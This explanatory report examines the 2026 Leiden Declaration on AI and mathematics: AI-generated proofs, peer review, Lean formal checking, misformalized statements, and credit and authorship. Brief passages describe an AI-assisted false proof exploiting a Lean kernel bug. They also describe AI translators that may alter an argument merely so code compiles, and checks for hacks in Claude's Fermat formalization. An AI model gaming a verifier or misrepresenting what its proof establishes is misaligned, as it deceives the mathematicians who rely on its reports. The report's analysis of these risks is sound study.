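# The Leiden Declaration's research-integrity concerns about AI-generated mathematical proofs

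## What the Leiden Declaration says and where it came from

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026) is an eleven-page statement about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on mathematical research. Sixteen researchers published it on 2 June 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the profession's worldwide body. They argue that recent AI systems threaten five values of their discipline, and they make 23 recommendations in response but do not ask for a ban. Four of their worries bear directly on research integrity: AI systems produce proofs that look right but are wrong; they reuse people's ideas without citing them; authors and companies do not disclose their use of AI; and the technology may skew what mathematicians study and what the profession rewards.

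### Proofs, papers and software

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from accepted axioms and earlier theorems and reaches a new statement by steps that a trained reader can check one at a time. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. The prime factors of that number must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A computer search could never have settled this, since it can only find more primes. The proof settles the question permanently and shows readers who follow it why the statement is true. However, a single wrong step in a proof can leave its conclusion unsupported.

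Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026), a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, starts with the crude goal of solving as many open problems as possible and expands it into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and the result enters the standard theory of its field. He concludes that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Not every mathematician would hold a paper to such a demanding standard.

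Other mathematicians do most of the verification, through peer review. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more referees who know the subject, and they report on whether the argument holds and whether the result deserves publication. They do this voluntarily and, as Tao notes, largely without credit. Because refereeing is slow, mathematicians usually release a preprint first, a version made public before peer review. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free server whose moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read there, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Readers of a new preprint can rely only on the author's word and their own judgment.

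A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to generate new text. It can write a proof in the ordinary prose and symbols of a research paper, but has no built-in guarantee that the steps are correct. An AI-generated proof is one whose main steps came from an AI system, even if people later rewrote it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, a notation exact enough for a machine to process. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant in research mathematics, and others include Rocq and Isabelle. Formalization is the work of translating a statement and its proof into a formal language, and AI systems now do a good deal of it.

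### From a workshop to a declaration

Accounts of the declaration's beginnings differ slightly. *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in Eindhoven's university newspaper, Cursor, gives the account of Jim Portegies, a mathematician at the university who later ran the drafting. He recalls that Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, met in a pub during a conference in Cambridge. They agreed to start work on a document with the wider community at the next conference they would all attend. Bryna Kra, another of the drafters and a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Rényi Institute (2026), Hungary's centre for mathematical research, that the idea first emerged at that next conference, in a working group on policy.

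The Lorentz Center at Leiden University hosted the conference, Mechanization and Mathematical Research, in September 2025. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from 10 countries attended, some with experience in industry or government. Kra described short presentations followed by many breakout sessions.

Its five organisers published their own conclusions in March 2026 in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026). They report that participants were far from united. Some liked the idea of computers freeing them from the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others suspected that those parts held something essential to the craft. Some wanted formal proofs to play a greater role in research and teaching, and others argued for the opposite. The organisers caution against simple generalisations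 about what mathematicians value, but they found broad agreement on one principle, that new technology in mathematics should be guided by mathematicians' own values rather than by its internal logic or its developers' commercial interests.

Commelin and colleagues then discussed teaching, academic control of the tools, and ethics. On ethics, they proposed a nonbinding "living statement of ethical principles", which professional societies would ideally maintain and adapt as the technology changed. As a precedent, they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. They added that a group of participants had already started on such a statement in Leiden.

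That group became the declaration's working group. Harris (2026) recalls in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that sixteen participants began drafting at the end of the conference week. They included two of the five organisers, Mateja Jamnik and Ochigame. Kra remembers that the plan was for no more than two pages, but after eight months of online meetings the declaration had grown to eleven. Ochigame explained in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that it took so long because the group had decided to publish only once it reached full consensus, and it debated every point in detail, which "tested everyone's patience". Portegies saw his job as finding where the different viewpoints overlapped.

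Harris, who reproduced the press release in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, as *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026), writes there that the authors' relations to AI were extremely varied. Under the consensus rule, every sentence therefore needed the consent of both enthusiasts and sceptics, which probably also softened the text. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, one of the bodies that endorsed the declaration, calls its recommendations "intentionally modest". However, all sixteen authors list a university as their affiliation and none lists an AI company, so the companies whose conduct the declaration criticises had no vote on the wording.

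### Five values and five threats

The working group listed five numbered values and five numbered threats, and wrote that recent developments in AI threaten each value. The lists can therefore be read in pairs, though some pairs match better than others.

The Leiden Declaration holds that proofs give their conclusions the highest degree of certainty and also convey why those conclusions are true, and that the scientific integrity of mathematics rests on both. It warns that current automated techniques can produce plausible arguments that are unreliable or plainly incorrect, and that readers struggle to distinguish these from real proofs. The warning includes formalizations, because the computer's encoding of a concept may not match what a mathematician means by it. The declaration adds that the pace of these developments strains the system of review. Scientific American likewise reports that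 editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at Oxford, said in the press release that the volume matters because inaccurate drafts are easy to produce, and other people build on them once they enter the literature.

The Leiden Declaration's next concern is credit. Mathematical results have identifiable authors, who take credit for the discovery and are responsible for its correctness, and the profession's idea of merit depends on this. The declaration warns that AI models trained on published work frequently produce output without properly citing the people whose work went into it. It also objects on legal grounds, saying that many models rely on data that developers obtained by exploiting licences and access arrangements made without AI in mind, or by violating copyright.

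The third value is transparency. An argument may be extremely long or hard, but in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it. The threat the group pairs with this value concerns incentives. The profession may begin to reward the use of AI, and work on the sort of problem AI can handle, for its own sake, which would disrupt hiring, funding and recognition. Researchers without access to the technology would lose out, as would those who refuse to use tools from organisations whose values they reject. The press release in Silicon Reckoner connects this threat to transparency. It says mathematicians may soon need the latest proprietary models and expensive computing to produce competitive results at all. They would then depend on closed equipment to find proofs, even though nobody should need it to understand them.

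The Leiden Declaration discusses secrecy under its fourth heading, on evaluation. Mathematicians want to judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. The declaration argues that they cannot do so when results appear in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper or the information needed for a scientific assessment. It says these announcements are timed to suit the market. They often overstate the software's role and understate the earlier human work behind it, and they present success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning ability. In an example from Scientific American, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

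The fifth threat is to mathematicians' autonomy. Mathematics produces understanding and judgment in the people who do it, as well as theorems, and they have long chosen their own questions and methods. The Leiden Declaration warns that as technology companies become more involved, questions may gain priority because they suit automation, regardless of what experts think of their deeper significance, and that broader understanding of the field could be permanently lost. It also says that tight university budgets give researchers a reason to work with companies on unequal terms, and that students and early-career mathematicians often bear a disproportionate share of the harm from all five threats.

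Among the integrity concerns, unreliable proofs and missing credit each have their own numbered threat, but undisclosed AI use does not. The passage on press releases covers companies that withhold how they got a result. The first recommendation applies to individual authors who quietly use a chatbot. It asks mathematicians to disclose their automated tools, including proof assistants, but does not call nondisclosure an offence. Commenting on that recommendation, Tao says more bluntly that the scenario to avoid "at all costs" is authors hiding their AI use to escape their peers' criticism.

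The concern about skewed research comes from two passages, one on incentives and one on autonomy. Together they predict that problem choice, hiring, funding and recognition will shift toward what AI can do or toward the people who have access to it. One may call this research bias, though the term is not the working group's. The term is useful because both passages predict the same shift, one in careers and the other in the questions researchers choose.

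### Whom the recommendations address

Eleven of the 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, eight are for mathematical organisations and not-for-profit research funders, and four are for policymakers in government and elsewhere. They range from disclosure and attribution to public computing infrastructure and regulation of the AI industry, and some rest on concerns well outside research integrity, such as warfare, mass surveillance and environmental damage. A separate appeal to commercial AI has no numbered items. There, the Leiden Declaration says that mathematicians have a recognised standing in public policymaking but no comparable role in corporate decisions. It calls on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet, at minimum, the standards the profession expects of its own members, and to let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy.

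### What the signatures show

More than 130 people had signed the declaration by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo. Cursor reported more than 1,500 signatures in the first days, and Harris more than 2,100 on 11 June. Later that month, Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* put the count above 2,300. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a research paper from August, gives around 3,000. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page now lists 4,443 names, and its home page, which also carries an endorsement from September 2026, lists 4,445.

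Anyone aged 16 or over may sign the Leiden Declaration, whatever their profession, according to its *Terms of participation*. Institutions cannot sign, but the organisers display their endorsements separately. Signers verify themselves through ORCID, a register of researcher identities, or through a link sent to an email address, and neither method confirms the affiliation they enter. The signatories include many professors of mathematics, as well as a professor of digital forensics, a software engineer and an undergraduate. Harris described the early signers as mathematicians, and most of them may well be, but the list is not enough to confirm it.

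People who sign the declaration publicly support the text as it stands, but they need not agree with all of it. Kra said signers are not expected to accept every word, and the union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, said much the same of his colleagues. One signer from the technical university in Lausanne used the comment field to object that the text understates the philosophical problems of using AI, above all as a "research assistant" that replaces conversation between people. There is also no way to sign against the declaration. Leiden University acknowledged critics who wanted the profession to embrace the technology and others who thought the declaration did not go far enough, but nobody counted them. The number of signatures therefore shows that several thousand people publicly supported these concerns, but not what share of the world's mathematicians agrees with them.

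### A text from May 2026

The Leiden Declaration states that it reflects AI technology and mathematical practice as of May 2026. The organisers of the Leiden conference had wanted a living document, but the published text is fixed, and Kra said in June that she expected no revision for at least a year. In September, Tao (2026) announced a separate declaration by 25 Fields medallists, himself included, a week after AI had "toppled one of math's biggest open problems", according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. A description of AI systems' errors as of May may no longer apply to newer systems, and concerns about credit and access may have grown more pressing as the results have become more important.

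The declaration also presents no data. It cites other codes and statements of principle, but no study of how often any of the harms occurs. This is normal for a document meant to set out values and ask for action, but it means that the threats rest on claims of quite different strength. Some claims are about what is possible, such as that automated techniques "can" produce deceptive arguments and that incentives "may" shift. A few well-documented cases would support the first, while the second is a forecast that only careful measurement over time could confirm. Other claims are about frequency, such as that models "frequently" fail to cite properly and that companies "often" announce results without a paper. These can be tested only by counting cases, and the results would matter in practice because a journal would respond differently to a fault in one AI-assisted paper in three than to a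 fault in one in a hundred.

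## Why a wrong AI proof is hard to catch, and what formal checking fixes

The Leiden Declaration's claim that AI systems can write convincing but faulty proofs is plausible, because people have always written such proofs too. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1908, a prize of 100,000 gold marks was offered for a proof, and 621 incorrect attempts followed within a year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. It is less clear whether the habits that kept bad human proofs out of the literature also work on AI-generated ones.

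### How referees read a proof

A research paper leaves out steps that an expert could supply, so a referee who wanted to check every line would first have to write many of them. Few referees do this. They usually begin by judging whether the result is plausible, asking whether it agrees with the examples they know and whether it would imply something they believe to be false. Then they look at the method. If the paper uses a technique that has worked on similar problems, they mostly want to know what it does differently and why nobody had proved the result before. Finally, they spot-check parts of the proof, such as the passage where the difficulty ought to lie or a cited result whose conditions look strict.

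This way of reading catches a lot, though sometimes slowly. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it. Two months later, one of them asked him a question that exposed a critical gap. He needed about a year to repair it, eventually with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Few papers receive that much attention. The episode also shows how much checking depends on an author who can answer questions. Someone who submits a chatbot's proof may be unable to say which of its steps are delicate.

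Experienced referees also notice how a paper is written. An author who misuses standard terms, seems not to know earlier work, or becomes vague where the argument gets hard has quite likely made a mistake nearby. A language model is trained on papers that are mostly correct, and it can write a false step as fluently as a true one. Referees then lose their quickest way to locate likely errors and must check more of the argument to reach the same confidence.

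Quick judgments can also lead mathematicians to dismiss correct work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2026 a stranger emailed him to announce a complete formalization. Buzzard recalls on his Xena Project blog, in *FLT* (2026), that he dismissed the sender as a crank, but the sender was telling the truth.

### Errors that read well

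Some mistakes are especially hard to see in fluent text, such as citing a lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) where its conditions do not hold. For example, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 always has a largest value if the interval includes its endpoints. Without the endpoints it may have none, because a function such as f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. A proof that applies the lemma to the interval without endpoints looks sound because the lemma is real and the citation is accurate. To catch the error, the reader has to remember the condition and notice that it fails.

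An argument can also skip a case. Suppose an author claims that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p. This is false for p = 2 and p = 3, where the expression equals 3 and 8, but the following proof misses both exceptions. The expression equals (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, these factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it cannot be p, because p is prime. The product is therefore divisible by both 8 and 3, and so by 24. The proof is correct for every prime from 5 upward, but the step "since p is odd" fails for p = 2, and the step "it cannot be p, because p is prime" fails for p = 3.

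A change in the statement being proved is even harder to spot, because every step of the argument may be valid. For example, a paper might state that an equation has no integer solutions, while its proof assumes from the first line that the numbers are positive. The proof then doesn't cover zero or the negative numbers. To find the fault, a referee must compare the stated theorem with what the proof establishes.

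AI-generated proofs also still contain calculation errors. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, and that three have since been retracted because of a sign error. That rate is low, but it includes only errors found in the first few weeks.

### An illustration of review load

The harm from such errors depends on how many faulty papers journals receive and how many the referees miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that journals receive 100 papers, of which 90 are correct, and that referees accept every correct paper but miss the error in 20% of the wrong ones. They accept 92 papers, 2 of which are wrong. Now add 100 AI-generated papers, of which only 30 are correct. If referees miss errors at the same rate, they accept the 30 correct papers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. In total,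 they have accepted 136 papers, 16 of which are wrong, so the share of accepted papers that are wrong has risen from about 2% to about 12%.

Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Papers received | Wrong papers that referees miss | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 only, 90 correct | 20% | 92 | 2 (2.2%) |
| 100 more, 30 correct | 20% | 136 | 16 (11.8%) |
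| 100 more, 30 correct, referees overloaded | 40% | 152 | 32 (21.1%) |
| 100 more, 30 correct, better checking | 5% | 124 | 4 (3.2%) |
| 100 more, 90 correct | 20% | 184 | 4 (2.2%) |
| 100 more, 98 correct | 20% | about 190 | about 2 (1.3%) |

Additional papers raise the share of wrong results in the literature if they are worse than the old ones, and the share rises further if the extra work tires referees and they miss more errors. If the new papers are as good as the old ones, the share stays the same, and if they are better, it falls. To keep the share at its original 2.2% with 80 wrong papers coming in, referees could miss only one wrong paper in 30, instead of one in five.

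One measurement of the quality of AI-generated proofs comes from a Google DeepMind trial, cited in *LeanMarathon* (2026), on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Adding a second hundred papers of that quality would make more than one in six accepted papers wrong. But these were raw candidates from 2025, and a careful author would screen such output before submitting it.

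### What a proof assistant guarantees

Formal checking directly targets the miss rate. Someone first writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, using precise definitions. Many of these come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts have reviewed. Then a person or an AI system writes a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if a rule of the logic permits it. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from insight or a million failed guesses. The rest of Lean is much larger and may contain mistakes, but no proof counts until the kernel has accepted it.

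Finally, Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Most work uses the same three, including the axiom of choice, all of which mathematicians routinely accept. A user can add new axioms, including one that asserts the theorem itself, or write the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Code containing either can compile, but the list of axioms reveals both.

Formal checking catches the first two errors above, however well the proof is written. To use a lemma in Lean, an author must prove that each of its conditions holds, so nobody can apply the lemma about largest values to an interval without endpoints. Lean also rejects the argument about p² − 1 at the step "since p is odd", because that step needs a proof and there is none for p = 2.

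Bartosz Naskręcki, a member of the declaration's working group, describes the guarantee in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* as absolute "relative to a tiny trusted kernel". The qualification matters because the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The kernel accepted the invalid proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. His team pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

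Experts drew different lessons from this. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that many proof assistants have had soundness bugs, but says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. De Moura replies in effect that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Both points can be true, but de Moura's is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a proof today, because it suggests running several checkers and keeping them up to date.

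The kernel has also become safer. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own consistency, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Users must still trust the compiler that builds it and the set theory behind the consistency proof. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Its creator, Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. Kernel bugs are therefore probably the smaller part of the remaining risk.

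### Proving the wrong statement

Most of the remaining risk lies in the formal statement. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes that statement, but it cannot check whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, suppose someone tries to state the exponent-3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that a³ + b³ never equals c³ for any natural numbers a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it because it is well-formed.

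Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, the author might try to repair the statement by adding conditions and accidentally require c to be greater than 0 and less than 1. No natural number meets that requirement, so the statement is true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will certify a one-line proof of it.

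*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, defines a misformalization as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. The error may come from the translation alone, from the translator's guess at a detail the original left out, or from the original text, if its author wrote something other than what they meant.

Erdős problem 124 seems to be an example of a fault in the original statement. In late November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, produced a Lean proof of it without human help. In the thread opened by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Buzzard first asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, then explained that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle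 had solved the easier one, from two obscure 1997 collections. The harder one, from a 1996 paper, appeared to be untouched. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's diagnosis that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from a known result.

Nobody cheated, and Lean worked as it should. A Harmonic mathematician said he believed the formal statement matched the problem as the website stated it, and Bloom agreed that Erdős had asked that question at least once. Bloom could only speculate about whether Erdős had miswritten it. Even so, people who heard that AI had solved a problem open for 30 years got a misleading impression, and it took an expert on that problem to correct it.

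Some statements are much harder to check than others. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about sequences of whole numbers carry a relatively low risk because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations. At the other extreme, Buzzard points to the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on definitions contained in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and in November 2026 he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so unprovable. This is decent evidence, but it rests on the kind of plausibility argument that formal checking was supposed to replace.

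Formal code sometimes omits a paper's main result. In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but Buzzard estimates that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper can easily assume that the file covers the main result.

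Buzzard therefore recommends checking whether any such code states the right theorem, compiles, uses only the expected axioms, and is accepted by a second kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the results of these checks on the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small site, but its experience fits the general pattern of sound logic being described inaccurately.

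### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

The formalization that Buzzard had mistaken for a crank's is the largest test of these methods so far. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It runs to more than 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, and uses some 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded once they had a shared map of the theorems still to be proved. According to Anthropic, people occasionally suggested priorities but supplied none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the single line that states the theorem.

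Nobody could referee 13 million lines by reading them, so Buzzard began by trying to compile the code. He used a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because unknown AI-generated code could in principle delete his files. The machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine, though it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

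Next he ran comparator, a standard tool for checking a finished proof against the statement it is meant to establish. Anthropic reports that the theorem matched Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem and used only the three standard axioms. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the statement, which requires a, b and c to be greater than 0 and so rules out the counterexample 0, 1, 1.

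Buzzard also looked for cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the flagged lines himself, about 100 in all, and found that they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

These checks took far less work than refereeing a long paper because the theorem is easy to state. One person can read the formal statement in a minute and let the kernel check the proof. The case is also favourable because mathematicians already knew a correct proof, and the agents followed a published account of it.

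The result also shows how Lean handles missing cases. Claude's main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier Lean project had already covered a class of primes that includes all the smaller odd ones, as Buzzard explains on the Xena Project blog. A referee might not notice if an ordinary paper left out those smaller primes, but Lean could not have certified the full theorem without them.

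### Checked proofs and understanding

Lean's kernel checks the Lean proof, not the written proof that accompanies it. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones and others used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated established a mathematical error. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a stronger complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system whose only goal is code that compiles may change the argument while translating it into Lean, so compiled code does not show that the original text was correct.

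They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often translations go wrong in practice. Their more important point is practical. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true whatever the paper contains. But people learn from the paper, and a reader who studies a flawed argument because "Lean checked it" will learn something false.

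Even when the two match, a checked proof may explain nothing. Lean requires every step, however trivial, so the main idea can appear unmarked among thousands of routine lines. Buzzard writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from Anthropic's formalization, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and the code follows the early literature. Formal checking completes verification, the second of Tao's five stages, but explanation and digestion remain. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand.

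*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) discusses a company's AI agent that completed the formalization of a celebrated theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. Avigad directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which supports this technology, but he called the formalization, on its own, "close to worthless". Nobody had doubted the theorem. The people who began the project wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, whereas AI systems tend to write long-winded proofs that serve only the immediate goal. His verdict applies to results that mathematicians already trust. Certainty is very valuable for a new AI-generated proof that no expert has digested, because people then know that the argument deserves their time.

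### Gowers's reply

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, took part in the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026), he wrote that the threat of unreliable proofs "feels like less of a problem now than it did last September", because the best language models now hallucinate much less and autoformalization keeps improving. He had just used Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean.

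Both reasons are good, and the Fermat formalization two months later strengthened the second. With fewer hallucinations, more of the incoming papers are correct, which moves the outcome in the table above from the second row toward the fifth. Easy formalization also lowers the miss rate and spares referees the slowest part of their job.

Formal checking, however, protects only the papers that come with it, and more than half of OpenAI's 722 papers had none, including the three with the sign error. The Leiden Declaration accordingly asks authors for formal proofs where feasible. The mathematician in Gowers's example, who knows no Lean, can obtain a formal proof but cannot confirm without help that it proves the intended theorem. Someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and readers are scarce. When The Next Web reported on the Fermat proof, Mathlib had around 3,000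 open submissions, with more than 600 active in the review queue. It does not currently accept reviews by AI.

Gowers is at least as worried about mathematical understanding as the Leiden Declaration is. He thinks language models are already often quite good at explaining proofs and will get better, but he fears that people will stop putting in the years it takes to become an expert. He compares this to a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and he thinks a revival would take decades.

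## The argument about citation, credit and authorship

Formal checking can establish that a proof is correct, but it doesn't record whose ideas the proof uses. Authors do that by citing earlier work, and careers depend on those citations. In an essay about the declaration, titled *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematics professor Bachman notes that a mathematician can spend years on a theorem and gain nothing directly except one more line on a CV. Grants, invitations and promotion come later, and only if other people know whose theorem it was. Bachman criticises much of the declaration but agrees that AI developers must deal with missing citations.

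### How training separates ideas from sources

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this for an enormous number of passages and keeps the final numbers. Each number is then the total of many small adjustments, and a total doesn't show which amounts were added, just as a bank balance of 1,000 euros might come from one deposit or fifty. A trick from a 1998 paper can therefore shape what the model writes even though the numbers don't show where the trick came from.

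The model may still be able to name the paper, because titles and authors also appear in its training text. But it generates a citation as likely text, and nothing in that process checks that the cited paper contains the trick. Researchers can estimate which training documents influenced an output, but the methods are approximate and require a lot of computation. Influence also doesn't establish who deserves credit, since a model may have learned a technique from fifty textbooks when one person invented it.

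A literature search leaves a record, because the software can log each query it sends to a database and each document it retrieves and passes to the model. Anthropic (2026) published detailed transcripts of Claude's work on an August result about the Riemann zeta function, so readers can follow how the model reached it. But even a complete log covers only what the model looked up, so it would miss the source of a trick the model absorbed in training and used without searching. People also forget where they learned things, but in a small field a colleague or referee often remembers.

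### Four failures of credit

Suppose an AI system proves a new bound using a trick that Lind, a hypothetical mathematician, published in 1998. The resulting paper might cite "Lind, 2003", an article that does not exist. This error is embarrassing but fairly easy to catch, since anyone can search for the article and a program can do most of the searching.

If the paper uses Lind's trick without a citation, checking the bibliography won't reveal the omission, because every entry in it may be accurate. To notice it, somebody has to know Lind's work and recognise it in the proof.

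Lind may also have proved the entire bound in 1998, in a journal that few people read. If the AI system proves it again and neither the authors nor the referees notice, the result is an unrecognised rediscovery. The proof is correct, but the paper wrongly presents it as new. Readers can't tell from the output alone whether the system found the argument independently or reassembled Lind's from its training data. Lind has priority in both cases, but the paper's idea came from her only in the second.

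Finally, the paper may cite Lind correctly while the company announces that its AI solved the problem. The AI then gets credit that belongs partly to Lind and to everyone else whose theory the proof needed. An announcement can at least be corrected quickly. OpenAI amended its announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations to recognise Spanish researchers' contribution, according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026).

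Even perfect citation would not keep Lind visible for long. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not normally the results behind those. If one AI-generated paper cites Lind and a hundred later papers cite only that paper, her name appears once. Bachman expects AI-generated proofs to multiply faster than human ones, so that human credit shrinks however well developers behave. He finds nothing in the recommendations that addresses this. Older papers dropped out of bibliographies long before AI, and hardly anybody cites Euclid, but the papers that replaced them had human authors, so the citations still went to people.

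### From responsibility to authorship

The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Its working group gave reasons in several places without setting them out as an argument, but they amount to this:

1. Credit for a result and responsibility for it belong together.
2. Only people can bear responsibility.
3. Therefore only people should be authors.

Tying credit to responsibility is a sensible rule for bylines, because authors who will gain reputation from a theorem, and be embarrassed if it is false, have a good reason to check it. But the rule doesn't describe credit in general. A colleague who suggests the key idea is thanked in the acknowledgements but isn't responsible for the proof, and an author who dies before publication keeps the credit but can no longer answer for the work. Theorem names also don't always accurately record who came first, as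 Enayat, a logician at Gothenburg, observes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026).

AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, says in its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), that authors in mathematics should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group adds that AI can now output arguments that the person who prompted it cannot understand or verify. If credit requires responsibility, that person should not be an author either, and the paper may have no author.

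The premise that only people can bear responsibility for a proof is much more convincing when applied to software than to institutions. Responsibility partly involves answering questions about the proof and repairing mistakes, and a model can do a good deal of both. It also involves having something to lose. A model has no career to damage, and its developer may replace it within months, but a company does have something to lose and can also withdraw a paper. The Leiden Declaration assigns responsibility "exclusively" to "the human authors", which leaves no obvious place for a company that owns the model and publishes the result itself.

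Even if both premises hold, they establish only that no machine should be an author, which leaves open whether every result has a human author.

### Gowers's objection

Gowers favours crediting the ideas that AI may have used, and he agrees that mathematicians now value the ownership of results, but he doubts that they should fight to preserve it. He imagines AI systems that read the literature by themselves, solve many of the problems they find there, and formalize the solutions so that nobody seriously doubts them. No person could take credit or responsibility for these results, and Gowers asks whether mathematicians should call them undesirable and a threat to their values.

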